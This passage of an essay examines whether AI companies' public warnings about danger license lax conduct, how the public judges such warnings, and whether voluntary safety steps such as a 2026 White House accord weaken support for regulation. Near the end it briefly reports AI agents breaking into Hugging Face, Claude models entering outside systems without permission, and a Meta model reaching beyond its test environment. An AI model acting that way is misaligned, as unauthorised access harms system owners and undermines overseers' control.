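The design cannot show that the link is causal, however. A large company with many factories has more opportunities for both good works and harm, and it attracts more reporters, who find more of each. Companies that expect trouble may also do good works in advance to build goodwill, which would reverse the causation. The requirement for press coverage could add to these problems if chief executives become famous partly through good works and scandals. With only 49 companies, a few unusual ones could also shift the result considerably. The five-to-one ratio is an average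 in these data and should not be read as a rate at which companies trade good works for misconduct.

Other studies have found similar patterns and share some of the same problems. Burbano and Chiles cite research from 2018 in which firms that donated more went on to have more oil spills. A company with riskier operations has more reason to donate and is also more likely to spill oil. A 2024 study of Chinese firms found that those developing green technology often cut back on employee welfare or charity, particularly when the technology had won public recognition. The link with recognition suggests licensing, but a fixed budget for good works could also explain the cuts.

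Bouwman and Indriawan (2025), in *Moral Licensing at the Top*, tried to get closer to cause and effect by comparing companies before and after their chief executives won a prestigious award, such as one from *Forbes* or *Fortune*. They followed 1,405 firms listed in the United States between 2005 and 2022, during which 239 of the chief executives won an award. After an award, the estimated dollar cost of the damage from a firm's air pollution, including pollution by its suppliers, was about 14% higher than at comparable firms. The two groups had followed similar trends before the award.

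This design removes fixed differences between companies, such as being in a dirty industry, and improves on counting good and bad acts. But when Bouwman and Indriawan used a second method, better suited to awards given in different years, the estimated increase was 53%. The gap between the two estimates is too large to rely on either figure. The data provider also estimates some pollution from industry averages, so part of the increase may not reflect the companies' actions.

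The awards are an imperfect test of moral licensing because they honoured professional success rather than environmental conduct. Bouwman and Indriawan argue that success also gives leaders a sense of entitlement. That may be true, but entitlement is a different mechanism from feeling that one has been good. They also cite evidence that mutual funds side with management more often once a chief executive has become a star. An award might therefore increase pollution because shareholders object less, regardless of how the winner feels.

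The increase was larger where more of the chief executive's pay came in shares. Bouwman and Indriawan interpret this as a moral licence letting executives act on a financial motive. But an executive who gains from a higher share price has a reason to cut environmental spending with or without a licence.

### Policy on paper and practice under pressure

Sociologists who study organisations explain many such cases more simply as *decoupling*, a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice. Customers, legislators and recruits expect a company to take some problem seriously, so it publishes a policy, appoints someone to be responsible for it and issues reports, but managers' bonuses and deadlines still depend on sales and delivery. The gap can last because most of the people who read the policy never see the work. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to feel virtuous first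 or to lie. The people who wrote the policy may be sincere but have no power over the people who ship the product.

Licensing and decoupling are easy to confuse. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which came to light in 2015, fits decoupling better, because the company advertised clean cars while its engineers struggled to meet emissions limits at an acceptable cost. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a review of the theory, treats the fraud as a possible case of licensing because well-received reports about greener cars came before it. Bouwman and Indriawan also mention the company's very fuel-efficient XL1, though they warn that such cases cannot establish a mechanism. The cheating software was already in American diesel cars from the 2009 model year, several years before the XL1 went on sale, so the XL1 cannot have licensed the original decision to cheat.

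Boeing stressed safety in public but, according to the investigation that Bouwman and Indriawan cite, put speed and cost ahead of safety procedures on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Competitive pressure is enough to explain that choice. Showing that licensing also played a part would require evidence that Boeing's managers took more risks because of the company's good record.

If licensing is the problem, a company could give release decisions to people who had no part in its public warnings and receive no praise for them. If decoupling is the problem, that would change little, because the new decision-makers would face the same deadlines. The company would instead have to change what it pays people for, or give its safety staff the power to stop a release. The two can also overlap. Hong, Tirole and Zhang explain licensing itself as signalling, in a model with public and private spheres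 of conduct, and they report that a laboratory experiment confirmed the model's predictions.

An AI company could find out whether licensing or decoupling explains the gap between its warnings and its conduct. Suppose it requires certain safety tests before every release but lets senior managers waive some when time is short. If licensing is the cause, managers should grant more waivers after the company is praised for a public warning, even when deadlines and competition stay the same. The increase should be largest among managers who helped write the warning or closely identify with it. If decoupling is the cause, waivers should rise and fall with deadlines and rivals' launches. They should be about as common before the warning as after it, and managers who had nothing to do with the warning should grant them as often as those who helped write it.

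Records alone could still mislead, because companies tend to issue warnings when their models are improving quickly, which is also when competition is fiercest. The company could address this with an experiment in which managers judge old release decisions again, after half the managers, chosen at random, read about its record of speaking out on safety. If those managers approved more waivers than the others, that would be direct evidence of licensing. Using past cases would avoid putting the public at risk, though managers might be stricter in an exercise than in a real launch.

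No AI company appears to have published waiver records that would allow this comparison, or to have run such an experiment. Outsiders can sometimes show that a company broke a promise, but they can't tell from that whether its managers felt they had earned the right to break it or were short of time.

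## How the public judges a company that warns and keeps building

Outsiders rarely learn why a company fell short of its own warnings, but they still judge it, and voters, customers and recruits can all punish careless conduct. Observer licensing occurs when they judge a company more leniently because it has spoken frankly about danger. But if they think it preached one thing and did another, they may judge it more harshly than a company that said nothing. Psychologists have found both reactions in experiments about individuals.

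### When a good record excuses a lapse

*Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) describes three studies in which people judged someone who had done good and then behaved badly. In the pilot study, knowing about the good deeds made participants more forgiving. In the other two, their judgments depended on how plainly wrong the later act was and whether it concerned the same subject as the good deed.

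When the later act was blatantly wrong, a good deed made participants more lenient only if it concerned a different issue. They were readier to excuse sexual harassment by someone who had fought teenage drug use, but not by someone who had fought sexual harassment, because that person seemed hypocritical. When it was unclear whether the act was harassment, either good deed made participants more lenient, but only having fought harassment changed how they interpreted the act itself, as the theory of moral credentials would predict.

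A warning about AI safety and a lapse in AI safety concern the same subject. If Effron and Monin's results apply to companies, people would probably give a developer that warns the benefit of the doubt when a lapse has a possible innocent explanation, such as a shortened test or a vague safety report. They would probably not excuse it for openly breaking a published safety promise. They might forgive that breach more readily in a company known for funding medical research than in one known for its warnings.

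In *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace*, Ran, Hou and colleagues (2022) later tested how people judge blatant wrongdoing. They asked 355 students at Peking University to judge a character, Li, who hacked into other people's online gaming accounts and gave some of them to friends. Half the students had first read that Li's online campaigns raised nearly 800,000 yuan for earthquake victims. Their condemnation of Li averaged 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.85 among the other students.

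The effect was *d* = 1.41, far larger than the averages for self-licensing. About 92% of the students who did not know about the charity work condemned Li more than the average student who did. Both averages were above the neutral point of 4, so students who had read about the charity work still thought, on average, that Li had done wrong. They seem to have let the good deed offset part of the bad one, as the credits theory predicts. A second study, with 170 students, found a similar gap.

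The details of the story probably made the effect larger. Students knew nothing else about Li, so the charity campaign was half of the information they had. The campaign had also already helped people, whereas a warning helps only if someone acts on it.

In their last study, Ran and colleagues led students to identify with the wrongdoer, a bystander or the victim. Those who identified with the victim were the least forgiving. A company that warns of extinction is telling everyone who hears it that they are a potential victim, so the people most frightened by the warning may be the least likely to excuse the company. Investors and fellow engineers might be more lenient because they have more reason to identify with the company.

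### When people see hypocrisy instead

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposed that people dislike hypocrites for sending a *false signal*, rather than for inconsistency, weak will or knowing wrongdoing. Someone who condemns a bad act leads others to assume that they don't commit it. If they do commit it, they have gained a good reputation by deception.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five online studies in which researchers tested each step of this argument. In the first, 619 people read stories about wrongdoing, such as cheating in a chemistry exam or doping in a track team. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only if they had no information about how that character behaved. In the second, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than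 claiming not to do it. In the third, people thought worse of someone who downloaded music illegally while condemning the practice than of someone who did it and lied about it.

The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning it. But the admission had to concern the act they condemned. In the fifth study, participants judged hypocrites no less harshly for confessing to an unrelated but equally serious wrong.

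In the fourth study, admitting the behaviour removed the extra penalty for hypocrisy, but the honest hypocrites were judged no more favourably than people who had said nothing. If the same holds for an AI developer, admitting its own part in the danger would protect it from a charge of hypocrisy but would not earn it any leniency.

### A developer that admits its part

People often accuse AI companies of hypocrisy for calling the technology dangerous and building it anyway. Under the false-signal theory, that alone should cause little extra anger. Everyone knows that OpenAI builds AI, so Altman's warnings wouldn't lead anyone to think he abstains from building it.

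A warning can still mislead people about how a company builds. Listeners may assume that a developer so worried about accidents tests its models more thoroughly than its rivals. If they later learn that it tests less, they have reason to feel deceived. A company could prevent this by admitting the particular weakness. OpenAI made this kind of admission in its account of the Hugging Face intrusion, as did Amodei when he acknowledged milder incidents at Anthropic. Going by the fifth study, these admissions would soften the reaction to those incidents but not to something the companies had kept quiet about, such as a rushed evaluation.

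A rival theory is less favourable to candid companies. O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020), in *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, argue that people also see hypocrisy when someone enjoys undeserved moral benefits, even without deceiving anyone. Someone who uses good deeds to feel less guilty about a public wrong can therefore seem hypocritical. An AI executive who admits everything might still provoke anger if the admission appears to bring a clear conscience, favourable press and new recruits while the work continues unchanged.

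The characters in the hypocrisy experiments had also done fairly small things, often to other people. An AI developer admits to doing something that it plans to continue and that it says could kill the listener. Some people may find that more alarming than dishonest, and the experiments provide little evidence of how they would react.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics worry less about how people judge the company than about what its warnings make people overlook. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and agreed to ask for more research into the harm from smoking. He argues that the AI executives' approach is new because "they shift attention towards potential threats"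 instead of casting doubt on present harms. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but none of them observed it.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, likewise complained to the Associated Press in September 2026 that "once again we're talking about existential risk" while more immediate dangers lose priority (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). She gave the example of military AI, which she said is "already used to kill people". In the same story, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

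The argument dates back at least to the extinction statement of May 2023. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in the science magazine Undark that calling attention to a hypothetical threat requires far less of companies than fixing biased systems or reducing energy use. A *Nature* editorial from the same period urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

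If the critics are right about the public, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

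Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across the groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

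The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effects on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. A negative number would support the critics. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

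| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophic headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
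| Impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven results go against the critics' prediction, though only one of those six is statistically significant. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, so a fall of much more than a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is unlikely. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

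Polls taken after the warnings of September 2026 had similar results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control.

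Warnings about the distant future might still be convenient for companies if they leave the public worried but passive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public campaigns. It contends that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, and cites message tests with 1,063 people as evidence. Its authors work in advocacy and want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in which message works. Still, they identify a form of distraction that Hoes and Gilardi's ratings would miss.

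### Legislators and journalists

Survey participants can rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them. Legislative committees have limited hearing days and newspapers have limited reporters, so spending more time on extinction may leave less for deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi measured only survey answers, so their experiments cannot show whether this happens.

 

In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

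Kayser-Bril's evidence about politicians is a sequence of events. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

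Distraction could explain the sequence, but so could ordinary lobbying or fear of falling behind the United States. AI also became far more capable between 2021 and 2023, which would have changed the list of risks regardless of what executives said. Researchers could separate these explanations by counting hearings, amendments and articles about present harms before and after prominent warnings. The absolute numbers matter more than the shares, because if coverage of extinction grows while coverage of discrimination stays level, discrimination's share falls even though nobody has neglected it.

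Present and future harms have also become harder to separate. The Associated Press lists hacking incidents among the subjects that talk of unproven threats draws attention away from, yet Amodei cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for his September warning. The distraction claim better fits subjects that are easy to leave out of the essays, such as military use or the environmental harm from data centres.

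### Whether warnings advertise the product

Calo also wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing". A business may fear being left behind if it doesn't buy a technology powerful enough to end humanity. Serazio (2026) revived the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* after the September warnings, when both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

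Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that several company leaders, including Altman, gave the same warnings before they had companies. He adds that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or higher. This is good evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to raise their share prices. It is weaker evidence on whether the warnings help sales, since sincere warnings could do that too.

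If the companies' warnings are a form of advertising, they have not kept the general public's opinion of AI from getting worse. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polls in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, though about the same as in 2023. Many things besides the warnings could have turned people against AI, including fear for their jobs.

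Investors and corporate buyers are the more likely audience for such a pitch, and they may react differently from voters. Researchers could test their reaction by comparing sales inquiries or investors' valuations just before and after major warnings, excluding warnings that coincided with a new model. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about AI's benefits and published their data, so other researchers can check another part of the claim, whether catastrophic headlines also made AI look more useful.

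### What polls show about trust and regulation

By autumn 2026, most American voters did not trust AI company leaders, who were issuing the warnings, to make decisions in society's best interests, according to Johnson's *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) found that nearly three in four respondents thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm.

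| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | How much trust do you have in the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | A lot or some 27%, down from 31% in 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
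| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders, 8 October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders, 8 October 2026 | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | Extremely or very important, about 80% |

The questions are shortened here, and their wording affects the answers. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 53% chose harm. Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both; 52% chose that answer and 39% chose harm. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

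Support for regulation also predates the latest warnings. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, found support for slow and heavily regulated development in autumn 2025. The institute campaigns for that position, so independent polls are stronger evidence. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, more than 70% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Axios. The AP-NORC figure in October was lower, at 64%, but the questions differ too much for the comparison to show a fall.

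These figures don't suggest that warnings have made the public lenient, but they can't rule it out, because trust might have been even lower if the companies had said nothing. Quinnipiac's question about harm comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, and the answers changed little between March and September 2026. Its polls don't allow a similar comparison for trust going back to 2025, because in April of that year Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked instead whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests.

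Observer licensing also requires people to know which company gave the warning. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked Americans in May to describe six AI companies in their own words, and most knew too little to tell them apart. Any credit Anthropic earns by warning may therefore spread across the industry or disappear, as may the blame when one company has an accident.

Actions seem to be easier to remember than statements. In Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, some of the same respondents, across party lines, praised Anthropic for refusing to help the government with domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In an August survey, Just Capital (2026) found that 55% of Americans said a pause in development would increase their trust in AI models. Both results suggest that the public would give a company more credit for a sacrifice than for a statement, although a handful of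 comments can't represent the country and people are poor at predicting their own reactions.

Nearly all of these polls are American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide who thought AI products offered more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, though 52% said the products made them nervous. People may respond differently to a warning in a country where most are hopeful about AI.

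### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above varies whether a developer warns about its own product. Hoes and Gilardi changed the content of headlines, and the licensing and hypocrisy researchers studied individuals. A direct test may exist, but it does not appear to be widely known.

In a simple experiment, participants would read about a fictional AI company whose model causes an accident, then rate the company's blame from 0 to 100. Half would read that the cause was ambiguous, with experts disagreeing about whether longer testing would have helped, and the other half would read that the company ignored a test result that predicted the accident. Researchers would also randomly vary what participants learned about the company beforehand. In one version, the company has said nothing about danger. The results from the other three versions would differ depending on which theory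 is right.

| What participants learn | If warnings earn leniency | If people punish false signals | If people punish knowing about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| It warned about AI but did not mention its own weaknesses | Less blame than a silent company for the ambiguous accident, but not for the blatant one | More blame, at least for the blatant accident | More blame |
| It warned and admitted that its own testing was weak | Less blame for the ambiguous accident | About the same blame | More blame |
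| It said nothing, but a leaked memo shows that its leaders knew | About the same blame | About the same blame | More blame |

A public warning makes a company look candid, but it also proves that the company knew about the risk. The leaked memo shows that another company knew too but kept quiet. Comparing judgments of the two companies would isolate the effect of candour.

The experiment would need about 6,272 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. By the formula used earlier for licensing studies, detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2 between two groups takes about 392 people in each. Testing whether a warning's effect differs between the two accidents takes twice as many per group, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Four versions of the company and two accidents make eight groups of 784.

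Using a fictional company would keep existing opinions of OpenAI or Anthropic out of the results. But participants would read the warning and the accident report minutes apart. In reality, years might separate them, and many people would have forgotten the warning or never heard it.

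## Whether voluntary steps weaken support for regulation

A company that loses the public's trust may lose customers and recruits, but it may also face a binding law. It can try to make such a law less likely by restraining itself first. *Preemption of regulation* is a fall in the demand for a binding law, or in its chance of passing, because companies took a voluntary step beforehand. (In American law the word also means that federal law overrides state law, which is a separate matter.)

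A warning alone should increase public support for a law, because it makes people aware of a danger. But AI companies usually also promise to test their models, admit outside evaluators or slow down, and these promises may reassure the same people whom the warning alarmed.

### When self-restraint pays

Suppose a law that would cost a company 100 has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 40. If a voluntary step that costs 10 cuts the chance to 10%, the law's expected cost falls to 10. The company spends 10 and lowers its expected cost from the law by 30, so it will take the step even if it cares only about profit.

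Now suppose the law would be worth 200 to the rest of society and the step is worth 40. Before the step, society could expect 40% of 200, or 80. Afterwards it has the 40 for certain and a 10% chance of the 200, which comes to 60. People are worse off by 20, although the company has done something useful and can truthfully say so. (If a later law replaced the step instead of adding to it, the total would be 56.)

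Write *p* for the chance of a law without the step and *q* for the chance with it. The company profits from the step if

cost of step < (p − q) × cost of law

and the rest of society loses by it if

value of step < (p − q) × value of law

Both conditions hold in the example, since 10 is less than 30 and 40 is less than 60. The result depends heavily on *p* − *q*, which is how much the step lowers the chance of a law. If the chance fell only from 40% to 35%, the company would spend 10 to save 5 and would have no political reason to act. If it acted anyway, to please customers or because its leaders thought it was right, society would gain 40 and lose 10.

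Companies in the same industry also have to agree on who pays for voluntary steps. A law usually binds all of them, so when one company's restraint helps prevent a law, its rivals benefit too. Each company would therefore rather leave the expense to the others. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, describes protection from political pressure as a benefit that the whole industry shares. An industry that wants this protection as cheaply as possible will probably settle on commitments that nearly every company joins and that require little of each.

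Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, people who want a law must spend time and money campaigning for it, and a company can discourage them by voluntarily doing enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. They identified conditions under which this leaves everyone better off, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

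In the earlier example, the law is worth 200 to the public. Suppose that a campaign costs the public 60 and creates a 40% chance of the law, which would replace any voluntary step. If the company does nothing, people campaign because they can expect to gain 80 − 60 = 20. They would still campaign after a step worth 40, because the law would add 160, and 40% of that is 64. After a step worth 50, the law would add only 150, and 40% of that is 60, which equals the cost of the campaign, so people no longer gain by campaigning. They then have 50 instead of 20. The company might pay 15 for the step and avoid an expected cost of 40. Both sides gain because nobody has to pay for the campaign.

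The harder it is to campaign, the less the company needs to offer. At a cost of 70, a step worth 25 would be enough. Above 80, nobody would campaign and the company would not need to offer anything. The good result also requires people to know what the step is worth and the company to keep its promise after the campaigners stop. People can judge the value of a lower price or a cleaner river fairly easily, but few can judge that of an internal audit at an AI company. If they overestimate it, they may give up a law that would have served them better.

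### Tuna, cars and wind turbines

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports the main experiments on preemption. Monin is the psychologist whose hiring experiment with Miller began the research on moral credentials. The researchers surveyed voters, activists and government officials to find out whether voluntary action by companies would change their views on environmental laws.

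Some of the activists came from the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, which invited a random sample of its members, donors and email subscribers to take the survey. In late 2013, 2,374 of them completed it. The other activists had signed an online petition on climate change that the researchers co-sponsored. The researchers later emailed 10,710 of its signers, and 16% responded.

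*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) lists the questions, which covered six issues. For each issue, people first said whether the government should adopt a strict law. They answered again assuming that every company in the industry had taken a voluntary step, and a third time assuming that only half had. Some people read about a shallow step and others about a deeper one.

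| Proposed law | Shallow voluntary step | Deep voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of the waters where the tuna live | No fishing in 40% |
| Require new cars to get 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Label them from 2020 | Label them from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoid insecticides, which may harm bees | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales to farmers whose crops attract bees |
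| Ban plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink | At least 30% recycled content | At least 70% |
| Ban wind turbines where birds might be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer |

The shallow steps for cars and insecticides went only slightly beyond existing rules. For example, the rules already called for new cars and light trucks to average 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020, so a promise of 40 added little, though it would have applied to every car instead of to the average. By contrast, only 2% to 3% of the world's oceans were closed to tuna fishing, and most makers of packaged goods used well under 10% recycled material, so the shallow targets of 20% and 30% would have been large changes.

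Even relatively modest steps made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek the strict law. The effect was strongest when all companies took part. An earlier draft (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2017) reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. In either version, an industry gains more politically from getting its last few members to sign than from one exemplary company. The result for officials is the most worrying, because a company that persuades them doesn't need to persuade the voters.

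The questions may make preemption look more harmful than it was. Five of the six laws were bans, and people could answer only that the government should adopt the law, that it should not, or that they didn't know. Someone who cares about birds might sensibly prefer wind farms that kill 60% fewer birds to no wind farms. That person might also want the government to require that reduction, but had no way to say so. Support for a ban can therefore fall while support for a milder law stays steady, and most proposals for AI are much milder than a ban.

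The researchers also told participants to assume that the companies would do what they had agreed, whereas in politics people have to decide whether to believe that. Participants who had just asked for a ban then read that companies had acted, which may have suggested that they were expected to give a new answer. The researchers did test whether the sequence of questions had influenced the answers.

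### Replications with real companies

The legal scholars Kim, Macey and Underhill doubted that voluntary efforts would do much to raise or lower support for regulation. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance), they point out that earlier findings conflicted. One study had found that commitments by single companies moderately increased support for regulation, especially among conservatives.

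They gave several reasons why the effects might cancel out. A voluntary effort can make a law seem unnecessary, because a company is already fixing the problem. It can also make a law seem more practical, by showing that the change is possible. People may trust the company more, or may conclude that the problem must be serious if even businesses are worried. That last effect should be especially strong for AI, because the companies' own leaders describe the problem as a possible catastrophe.

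Kim and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the American population. In the first, only some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. Participants also read that Coca-Cola supported a law requiring bottle deposits, read that it opposed the law, or read nothing about its position. Both descriptions were accurate because the company has taken different sides in different places.

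The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They made people see Coca-Cola as more moral and credible, but the company became no more persuasive when it took a side. If AI companies are like Coca-Cola in this respect, a reputation for good conduct may not give them much influence over what the public wants from lawmakers.

Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to make opinion as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides about which few people have firm views and for which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect. They described Walmart's efforts to limit the chemicals, added praise from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and gave all participants arguments against regulation so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it.

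Support for regulation rose among people who read about Walmart. They scored about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who did not (about 0.14 standard deviations), and about 5 points higher than they had before reading. Readers thought Walmart less likely to oppose the laws, and people who thought so tended to support the laws more. Readers were also more inclined to think that the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support. The researchers did not randomly assign either belief, so these links to support are only correlations, but they fit the researchers' idea that voluntary efforts push opinion both ways at once.

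Walmart is only one company, however, and Malhotra and colleagues had found the strongest effect when a whole industry took part, so Kim and colleagues repeated that experiment too. They found no effect among participants as a whole. Among those who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points in 100, which was borderline statistically significant. The effect on voters was therefore very small even among those who had absorbed the message and were most likely to respond to it.

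This weakens the case for preemption through public opinion, but voluntary efforts could still help companies when they lobby regulators directly, or divert activists from seeking laws. Kim and colleagues studied only members of the public, and they acknowledge that their experiments reveal little about either possibility. Malhotra and colleagues' findings about activists and officials rest on the original surveys.

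### When someone calls the step greenwashing

If a shallow promise does reduce support for a law, critics might be able to restore that support by showing how little the promise contains. Kolcava tested whether they can.

Kolcava describes the demand for more government action as

R = R(P(L), M(L))

Here *L* is how much people think companies already do, *P* is how effective they expect further government policy to be, and *M* is how costly they expect further environmental action by business to be. If people think companies already do a lot, they expect a new law to achieve less (lower *P*) and further action to cost more (higher *M*), so *R*, their demand for a law, falls. Accusing a company of greenwashing, which means making itself look greener than it is, should lower *L* and so raise *R*.

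In late 2019, Kolcava surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults about plastic packaging in shops and emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, equal to almost 5% of the plastic waste from Swiss households. Another group read the same text about voluntary efforts, followed by an accusation of greenwashing.

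The accusation made people think the companies' voluntary efforts were less effective and less inclined to believe that protecting the environment was also good for profits. But it changed their support for new laws only modestly. People on the political right, whose views the accusation contradicted most, were more likely to respond by supporting a law.

A company might find this reassuring, since critics can expose a weak promise without creating much new demand for a law. Together with the American replications, though, the result suggests that opinions on regulation are hard to move in either direction. Where the promise had reduced support only slightly, exposing it could restore little. Many of the Swiss had probably already made up their minds, because 88% placed plastic waste or car emissions among the country's three most important environmental issues. Americans may have similarly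 settled views on AI, given how many favoured independent safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026.

Kolcava concludes that petitions and organised campaigns are a more promising check on business than broad shifts in opinion. When a company's promise is exposed as empty, campaigners can use it in ways that a survey doesn't capture, such as by taking it to a legislator who had relied on it.

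### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, American AI companies took a voluntary step of the kind that Malhotra and colleagues had found most effective. Their leaders met President Trump and joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump now prefers "super intelligence" as the name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei of Anthropic, Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use.

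The accord has four layers. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in training and in use, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and make sure that its models don't break into other systems. A separate internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

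The passage about breaking into systems followed incidents at three of the companies. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed that a model reached beyond its test environment.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". For now, the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that its scope and enforcement were unclear when he announced it. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold back a release. They also include no penalty and give the government no right to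 examine a model before its public release.

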